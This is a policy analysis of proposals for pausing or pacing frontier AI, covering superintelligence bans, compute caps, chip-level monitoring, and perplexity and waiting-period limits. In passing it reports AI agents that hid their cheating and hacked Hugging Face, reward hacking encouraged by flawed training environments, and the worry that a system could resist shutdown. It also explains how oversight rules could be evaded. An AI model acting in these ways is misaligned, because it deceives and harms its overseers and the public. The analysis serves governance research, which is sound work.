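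By the time a test is clearly positive, the developer already has the forbidden system. Its weights are a file that a thief or a foreign government could copy, and if the fears behind the ban are justified, the system may be able to resist shutdown. The new American department's duty to supervise the destruction of superintelligence would begin at this point, when it might be too late to destroy the system.

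To leave a margin, officials have to act below the legal line. How far below depends on the error in their tests, the pace of progress and the time they need to respond:

*point of intervention = legal line − test error − (monthly progress × months needed to respond)*

Suppose a ban sets the line for superintelligence at 100 on some agreed scale (the numbers here are invented). If the test can be wrong by 10 points, models gain 4 points a month and officials need three months to notice a problem and stop the work, they have to intervene at 100 − 10 − 12 = 78. If AI systems start to speed up research and the gain doubles to 8 points a month, officials have to intervene at 66. A superintelligence ban enforced at 66 is in practice a capability pause, because it also stops work on systems well below the line.

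Heavy penalties could create some of this margin without any official acting. If executives could go to prison for crossing a line whose exact position is unclear, a cautious company may stop well short of it. But a single reckless or overconfident company could still cross the line, and that would be enough to break the ban.

### Forbidding the steps before superintelligence

ControlAI would address the timing problem by restricting precursors, meaning the resources, skills and research that would bring superintelligence closer. Testers can measure some of these today. The ControlAI draft completely bans automated AI research, a precursor in which AI systems do a substantial part of designing and training other AI systems. Such research would cause the jump in monthly progress in the example above, so banning it would give officials more time to respond as well as an earlier warning.

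The draft also lists four dangerous skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. An AI system counts as having a skill if it can use that skill without meaningful human direction. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against any "material" improvement in these skills, defined as one that an expert would consider a meaningful increase. Developers might have to filter their training data, for example, or avoid rewarding certain behavior. Deliberately producing a material improvement would count as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a possible life sentence.

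This makes the ban much broader. A general-purpose model that gets better at programming usually gets better at finding security flaws too, and the draft explicitly requires ministers to cover abilities that carry over in this way. An AI agent that can run a profitable online business is partway to acquiring money independently. If ministers applied these rules strictly, companies could release few stronger models, and the ban on superintelligence would work as a capability pause, or even something close to a frontier halt.

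Ministers could also apply the precautions loosely. The draft requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk. Ministers would have to publish their reasons for thinking the precautions go no further than necessary, and would review those reasons at least every six months. They could also add new skills and new types of forbidden research by regulation, so the breadth of the ban would depend heavily on who was in office.

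Even the outright ban on automated research has a gap. An AI system counts as acting autonomously only if no person has specified or approved its aims and methods before each important stage. A laboratory could therefore avoid the ban by having an employee sign a form at each stage and letting the AI do everything else. The draft's definition of the dangerous skills guards against this by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory," but the draft has no such rule for automated research.

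The precursor traits in the Sanders-Casar bill include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display these traits, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign the department should watch for. OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their cheating before the bill existed, so a literal ban on systems that can deceive people would cover models in use today. If the traits are only warning signs, existing models are less likely to be banned, but the department has to decide for itself when to step in.

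Restricting precursors such as hacking skills and automated research is a good way to avoid acting too late, and probably the only one available to supporters of a superintelligence ban. But it also makes the ban much harder to accept, because it interferes with this year's products. A country could also restrict some precursors without banning superintelligence, and the British government's interest in targeted national security measures suggests Britain might do this.

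Computing power is the precursor that officials could measure most easily. The British draft would make designated suppliers keep a customer register and report their total capacity, and any supplier who suspected illegal use would have to tell the government. If a company's models seemed to be approaching a dangerous level, ministers could order it to stop using its chips for up to six months, and could renew the order. But the draft sets no general limit on the computing power a developer may use to train a model.

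## How long would a cap on training compute hold back AI?

Computing power is the one ingredient of AI that officials can count. Anyone can copy a program and send it abroad at almost no cost, but the thousands of chips behind a frontier model are expensive and use a lot of electricity. Only ASML makes the machines that etch these chips, according to *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human where Aguirre proposes his cap. TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and a few companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. With these firms' cooperation, a government could track most large clusters from the factory onward.

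How long a cap on training compute would work depends mostly on how fast the amount of computation needed for a given AI ability falls. That amount shrinks several-fold every year. Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium, which is also scarce and hard to produce, but the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink that fast.

### Limits on training, operation and construction

A government could cap the computation used to train a model, the computing capacity available to run it, or the construction of new data centers. Aguirre proposes the first two, at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for operation. By his rough conversion, the operating limit equals about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. In early 2025, no existing model had used that much computation for training,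 so the training cap would not have restricted any developer at first.

Bernie Sanders took the third approach in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026. It would ban building new AI data centers or upgrading existing ones. A site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or the equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Inspectors could apply the second test without knowing what the computers were doing, but it might also cover a scientific supercomputer not used for AI.

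The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met several conditions. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the economic gains, and include policies to prevent AI from displacing them. They would have to bar new data centers from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies, require the centers to create union jobs, and let local communities reject them. One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

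Only the first condition deals directly with dangerous AI, and it applies to products awaiting release. A company could meet it and still train a dangerous model for its own use. The bill is therefore poorly suited to someone mainly worried about superintelligence, though its other conditions might attract people who would never campaign on that issue.

The bill would also ban exports of AI data center chips to any country without comparable laws, which at present would mean nearly every country. It would block upgrades as well as construction, and so slow the growth of all AI computing in the United States, including the experiments and commercial services that a limit on training runs would not restrict.

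### How inspectors would check a cap

Inspectors would start with a register of chips. Manufacturers would report each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners would report where they installed it and whether they later sold it. Manufacturers already have sales records, but a useful register would also have to track chips that are resold or smuggled. Keep the Future Human notes that a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to register models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

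Next, inspectors would visit the data centers and compare the chips in the racks with the register. S. 4214 would let the Secretary of Energy inspect sites and issue subpoenas, but Congress has not passed it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted in June 2026 that no treaty obliged rival countries to accept a slowdown. Without some agreement, foreign inspectors have no right to enter a data center.

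Between visits, officials could monitor electricity use. Utilities already meter their customers, so a site that had registered 10,000 chips but drew enough power for 30,000 would attract attention. Power readings are much less useful for working out what the chips are doing, because a busy data center can draw a similar amount whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. An owner with a private generator could also avoid the utility's meter.

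To enforce a limit on training runs, officials would therefore need reports from the chips themselves. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key that it could use to sign messages. Aguirre describes several uses for this:

- **Location.** A monitoring station sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometers away, because a signal cannot travel faster than light.
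- **Connections.** The hardware lets a chip communicate only with other chips on an approved list. This limits the size of a cluster, since training a large model currently requires very fast connections between chips.
- **Metering.** A chip receives permission for a certain number of operations and stops when it has used them.
- **Proof of training.** The chips produce a cryptographic record of the code, data and amount of computation that went into a model.

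Parts of this technology exist. Phones can refuse unapproved software, and Apple can lock a stolen one remotely. Intel and IBM sell computing capacity that they can switch on later. Aguirre says that AI chips already contain the hardware for a first version of his system, which manufacturers could set up through software and firmware updates. A more secure version would require changes to later generations of chips. Until the newer chips replaced the older ones, inspectors would have to deal with many chips that were easier to tamper with.

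The construction ban would be the easiest of these limits to enforce, because officials could find most violations using building permits and aerial photographs. A limit on total capacity would require an accurate count of chips. A limit on training runs would require that count and a reliable record of how developers had used each chip, so it depends most on technology that governments have not yet put in place.

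### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Even perfect inspections would not stop researchers from finding ways to do more with the same computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, a developer under a fixed cap could do what would take *rᵗ* times the cap today. To hold abilities constant, officials would have to divide the original cap by *rᵗ*.

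If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, developers under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could after three years build models that would take 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. To prevent this, officials would have to lower the cap over those three years to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

The training compute needed to reach a given capability may fall faster than threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three earlier estimates that lie between about threefold and fourfold a year. One is from the research group Epoch AI, which found that the requirement halved every eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now puts the annual fall at severalfold, and possibly tenfold or more. How long a cap would last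 depends heavily on where in this range the true rate lies.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. It combines Epoch's estimates of training compute with scores on an index of model ability to track the least compute any developer had used to reach each score. That amount fell at different rates for different scores. The weighted average was a 60-fold fall per year, equivalent to halving every two months, and the median was about 16-fold. A commenter on the LessWrong forum argued that the 60-fold figure was too high, but also thought threefold was too low.

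A cap delays a dangerous ability only by the difference between when developers would reach it with the cap and when they would have reached it without one. Without a cap, developers would benefit from more chips as well as better algorithms. If the largest training runs would otherwise grow by a factor of *g* each year, and the ability needs *M* times the capped amount of computation with today's methods, then:

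*delay in years = log M ÷ log r − log M ÷ log (r × g)*

For *g*, the table below uses 2.6, the one-year growth factor for total computing capacity that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026. The largest runs could grow faster or slower than total capacity. The table also assumes that officials set the cap at the size of today's largest run, 10²⁶ FLOP in this example, and the dangerous ability would take 100 times as much compute.

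| Annual fall in computation needed | Equivalent today of a 10²⁶ FLOP run after three years | Cap needed to stand still | Delay from a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (older estimates) | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 23 months |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI, higher figure) | 10²⁹ | 10²³ | 7 months |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 4.1 × 10²⁹ | 2.4 × 10²² | 5 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI, weighted average) | 2.2 × 10³¹ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 months |

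At the threefold rate, developers would reach the ability after 4.2 years with the cap and 2.2 years without it. That delay of about two years could be very valuable if researchers used it well. At the tenfold rate, the cap would delay developers by seven months, less time than most governments take to set up an agency.

The higher rates probably overstate progress under a cap that bound everyone. They measure how little compute developers need to match an ability someone else has already achieved, often by learning from the leader's model. If nobody could train a larger model, developers would have none to copy. A cap in only one country would not prevent this copying, since developers there could still learn from foreign models.

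Some algorithms also help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an invented example in which a new method doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP but increases it a thousandfold at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to 2025 research it describes, most of the apparent progress in pretraining algorithms came from a handful of such methods. If that is right, part of the measured progress happened because training runs were growing, and progress would slow once a cap stopped that growth. Lowering a cap tenfold would also reduce developers' effective compute by more than a factor of ten, because their best methods would work less well on smaller runs.

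Progress could instead speed up if AI systems do more of the research. The table's delays are based on a constant rate of progress, so they would be too long in that case.

### Anthropic's training runs and existing laws

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, said people often overestimated how much computation the company used. He said most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took considerably less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The totals include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

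Going by McCandlish's statement, if governments had adopted Aguirre's 10²⁷ cap in early 2025, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in the following year would have used less than a tenth of the compute it allowed. The cap might have affected plans for larger models, but it would have done little to slow Anthropic, one of the world's leading developers.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run. He thinks this could happen even if nothing restricted the pace of the developer's research (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, as reported by 凤凰网). He also says computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data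 and reinforcement learning.

If Kaplan is right about both, limiting individual training runs is now a poor way to control progress, but limiting a company's total computing capacity could still work. Aguirre's rules do not count discarded trial models, so a company could use far more compute on experiments than on the model it kept. Sanders's construction ban would restrict those experiments too, at least by preventing the company from adding chips.

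Existing laws have a version of the same problem. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of them caps computation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP, so most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish did not say how many of Anthropic's models exceed that threshold.

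Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ in American law. A law can also miss dangerous conduct for reasons unrelated to its compute threshold. California's SB 53 did not cover the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

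The amount of computation needed for the very strongest models is less clear. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. That can be consistent with McCandlish's statement, which covers only most of one company's models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that better methods could now produce a similar model with 10²⁶. Outsiders have to guess because developers rarely publish these numbers. A government that wanted to choose a cap would first have to make developers publish them.

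BackslashN sees McCandlish's disclosure as bad news for any international agreement that depends on monitoring compute. About 8,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. They would cost about $250 million at the 2025 price and draw roughly 11 megawatts, including cooling and networking, which is slightly more than half the power threshold in S. 4214. A government could probably hide a site of that size more easily than one of the giant data centers that companies are building. Another commenter concluded that covert projects are easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require, which nobody knows yet.

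### Progress that the count may miss

Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, were about equally good at predicting text when pretraining ended. But after post-training, their scores on Anthropic's version of an index of general ability rose from 130 to 140.5, according to 凤凰网. Aguirre's cap would count post-training computation, but it would treat an operation that taught the model a dangerous skill the same as any other. Developers would have a strong reason to use their limited allowance on whatever training improved their models most.

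Distillation is harder to police. The large model's training counts toward Aguirre's total, but the chips used to train the small model would report only the new computation. An inspector would have to find out where the small model's training data came from, and its developer might not know the large model's total if another company had trained that model and kept the figure secret.

Keep the Future Human defines the count broadly, as every computation that could have changed the model's output, but excludes computation done before a person made "a significant change to the input." Without this limit, the count for a model trained on the internet might include the computation used to produce every AI-written web page. But the limit also means a developer could reduce the total by having employees edit the large model's answers before training on them. Officials would have to decide how much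 editing was enough, perhaps for millions of examples.

A cap on training also doesn't limit the computation companies use to run finished models. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than computing capacity as a whole. Aguirre's operating limit is meant to restrict this use, but it applies to each AI system separately, so a company could run many systems that each stayed below the limit. If the systems worked together, Aguirre's rule would count their computation together, but the count would restart if an employee rewrote their shared instructions.

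### A cap that has to keep falling

Governments that kept lowering a cap would at first regulate only a few of the world's richest companies. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a cap that started at 10²⁶ FLOP and was lowered to match would apply within three years to anyone who could run about 300 H100s for a year. If the computation needed fell tenfold a year, the cap would apply by then to anyone who could run eight H100s, which fit in a single server that many universities and small companies could afford.

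Chips also get cheaper, and Aguirre cites a trend in which the same computing performance costs about 30% less each year. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.3 million three years later. He acknowledges that a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long" if the historical gains in image recognition, about 2.5-fold a year, also applied to the most capable systems.

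Even a fixed threshold covers more developers over time, because developers keep using more computation to train their models. Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above any given threshold will grow at an accelerating rate. Lowering the threshold would cover still more models.

The reach of a compute threshold has already become a political problem for a much milder rule. In October 2026, Sacks attacked a draft federal bill by Anthropic that would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems, saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later argued that the costs to smaller developers could give the richest laboratories an advantage. Sacks was objecting to safety duties. A cap would stop the same companies from training these models at all, so they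 would probably oppose it much more strongly.

Lowering the cap could also take products away from people who use them. Aguirre's limit applies to running a model as well as training it, so once the cap fell below a model's compute total, the owner would have to withdraw it. The government could exempt older models, but it would have to decide whether their owners could keep improving them. Under Aguirre's counting rules, even a small update to fix a security flaw would add to a total already over the cap.

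Legislators could avoid voting on every cut by writing a schedule into the original law or letting an agency set the cap. They would still have to agree on how fast the compute needed to train a given model was falling. If the law lowered the cap threefold a year but the compute needed fell tenfold, then after three years developers could train models that would have required 37 times the original cap when the law took effect. If the law assumed a tenfold fall and the compute needed fell only threefold, companies could no longer legally train models as good as those they had built when the cap began.

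## Can AI development be stopped at a set level of capability?

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4." Because this threshold was based on capability rather than compute, it would not have needed lowering as algorithms improved. No leading laboratory stopped, and in September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which were much stronger than GPT-4.

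The letter did not define "more powerful," and the definition would have greatly affected what the pause covered. As Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, OpenAI's pretrained models were hardly better at predicting text in late 2025 than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. Apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from post-training. A pause on better pretrained models would have allowed most of the progress that a pause on higher science and programming scores would have forbidden.

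Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. His argument covers only technical research, and governments could still have used a 2023 pause to prepare for enforcement.

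In the autumn of 2026, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI each proposed limits of their own.

### Perplexity as a common limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed on November 22 that laboratories compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training.

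Suppose a model reads a sentence one word at a time and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If it gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on those words is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A model that was always certain and always right would score 1. For *n* words with probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*:

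*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)*

Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call pretraining loss.

OpenAI measures how well its models predict a collection of its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss, or prediction error, of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the mathematical model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, remarked that nobody had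 predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale. That makes it hard to choose a safe limit in advance.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

Perplexity has two practical advantages over the limits in earlier proposals. It falls when developers find better pretraining algorithms, so a perplexity limit would restrict efficiency gains that a compute cap misses. Developers can also estimate the loss of a large training run from smaller ones, so a laboratory could often tell before building a model that it would breach the limit. This is much harder with a ban on superintelligence.

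Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea on November 30 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and want laboratories to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman said the limits could rise as human abilities grew and confidence in safety measures increased (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

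Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. A perplexity score also does not compare a model with people, so someone would have to decide which loss is too far above human ability. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a fair description of a limit with no number. But a limit that rises with the evidence could still restrain a laboratory if someone outside it judged the evidence.

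### A waiting period for self-improvement

Amodei's proposals target recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company's models cannot yet do this. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His other reason for slowing down was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

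The September essay sets out three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei says explicitly that this kind of pacing does not mean halting training.

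On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic would adopt a shorter version of the speed limit as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future AI more capable, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

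Even if each two-week wait delayed progress by a full two weeks, Anthropic would have to train 26 new frontier models to delay progress by a year, or about four if the wait were 90 days. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, compares the policy to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

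| Proposal | Measure | Who decides | Condition for going further | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Power compared with GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse | At least six months pass | How to measure power |
| Pachocki | Perplexity and other measurements | Laboratories that accept the common limits | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Who judges compliance |
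| Altman and Brockman | Perplexity, and whether people can monitor the model | Laboratories together, with society deciding how far AI may exceed people | Evidence of adequate safeguards | The first limit, inspection and penalties |
| Amodei's waiting period | Whether a new model advances the frontier | Anthropic now, governments under the proposed law | 14 days now, 60 to 90 under the law | The boundary of capability research |

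Capability research is hard to define. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to do so for a related plan to limit the computing power that companies use for making AI more capable. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can use their remaining chips for safety research. They would rather count some harmless projects as capability research than miss projects that speed up AI, because companies would have a reason to relabel their work.

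Of these proposals, only the 2023 letter would have stopped development at a fixed level for a fixed time. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he would pause research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal.

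### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But he listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

One drawback is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

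| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses differ by at most 0.002. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own version of the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, a 22-point gain takes more than a year and a half. Epoch's scores for o1 and o3, about 143 and 147, are close to Anthropic's.

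A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. This result makes some sense, because GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and might well have become the stronger of the two with the post-training that o3 received. Kaplan writes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound." A perplexity limit is therefore best understood as a limit on the model that developers have before post-training.

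Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws around pretraining while companies turned to other methods, such as reasoning. Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026, starting with GPT-5.3. A rule based on only one stage of training would have missed much of the progress either before or during 2026.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a developer could deliberately increase a model's loss without weakening it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks a company could evade the limit this way at almost no cost.

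The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. In reinforcement learning, a model practices in environments that score its attempts automatically, and flawed scoring can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and says there is evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents. Under a perplexity cap, a company might train smaller models and use more reinforcement learning on each.

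This is the most serious objection, because the other two imply only that the limit would do less than its supporters hope. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to use as much reinforcement learning as they can, so it is uncertain whether the limit would lead them to use much more. Kaplan's comparison of models cannot show whether it would.

### How much a perplexity cap would slow progress

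Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, published an estimate on November 30. He studied 19 reasoning models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download them. Their developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026, and they range from 8 billion to one trillion weights. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each one and fitted a simple equation:

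*index score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date*

The yearly gain among models whose pretrained versions have the same perplexity, meaning they predict text equally well, is *c*. It was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models, whose perplexity was not held fixed, gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result also holds for the leading laboratories.

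If a dangerous ability lies 20 points above today's best model, developers would reach it in 1.5 years at 13.3 points a year. At 6.9 points a year, they would need 2.9 years, so the cap would delay them by about 17 months. Across Ivanov's interval, the delay could range from six to 33 months. Even six months is far longer than a 14-day wait, but the estimate assumes that every laboratory would obey the cap and none would cheat on the measurement.

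The study answers some technical doubts about OpenAI's figures. OpenAI measures loss on code, and the philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that the loss might have fallen partly because developers now train models on more code. Ivanov used web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and the choice of text made little difference. He also adjusted for tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Without an adjustment, a model that splits text into shorter pieces can appear to predict better because each piece is easier to guess.

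Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, especially if post-training and longer reasoning are the only ways left to improve. Under a cap, companies could move their best researchers and most of their chips to post-training. Progress would then slow by less than half, which is consistent with his phrase "at most".

Progress might also slow by more than half. Some open-weight models have probably improved through distillation from stronger closed models, which would also be under the cap. Post-training may also produce smaller gains if the pretrained models never improve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are unsure how much post-training depends on better pretraining. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to produce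 a superhuman AI researcher by post-training alone. That system could probably build more capable AI despite the cap.

### Cheating and stored progress

Larsen and colleagues show that a company can game a perplexity limit. Their example, which Ivanov also mentions, is a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite and it would pass any limit. An auditor would notice a missing letter immediately, but subtler tricks, such as training on data that worsens predictions in a way that is hard to undo, would be harder to catch.

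To catch companies that cheat, auditors would have to read their training code and data. They might also train the model further to see whether it had hidden abilities. This is much more intrusive than asking for one number, and even honest auditors could disagree about what counts as cheating. For example, if a company began training models to predict several tokens at once, its perplexity might get worse for a legitimate technical reason.

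Laboratories would also have to make their loss figures comparable. Each currently measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves but not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that laboratories should publish their figures even before that test set exists, because how each company's models progress is the most important information at first.

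Under a cap, researchers could still discover better ways to pretrain models. Companies would have a reason to keep looking, so unused discoveries would accumulate, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Another developer could obtain these discoveries through theft or a leak. A company that broke the agreement could quickly return to roughly the old trend, and so could the laboratories if they raised the limit all at once.

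Larsen and colleagues still favor the cap, if a reasonable third party applies it. In their view, an overhang is harmful on balance only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good, and laboratories might avoid a burst by raising the limit gradually. Their preferred version would also limit research on pretraining algorithms, which would make the proposal more durable but considerably broader, since officials would have to supervise researchers' work as well as the models they train.

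### Testing what a model can do

The obvious alternative to a perplexity limit is a limit on the finished model's score on a set of tasks. Many possible limits of this kind would separate GPT-4o from o3. Kaplan proposes three measurements alongside loss: a general capability score after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

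A general score can be fairly precise for a public model that many people have tested. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 is about three points wide, or less than three months of progress at the frontier. But the limit would apply to a laboratory's next model, which outsiders would not yet have tested. Companies would have to give evaluators access before release, and preferably before using the model in their own research.

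Tests of ability also stop being useful once every new model gets nearly all the answers right, because they can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that pretraining loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Adding harder tests can keep an index useful, but the governments or companies that set a limit then have to trust whoever chooses the tests and calculates the score.

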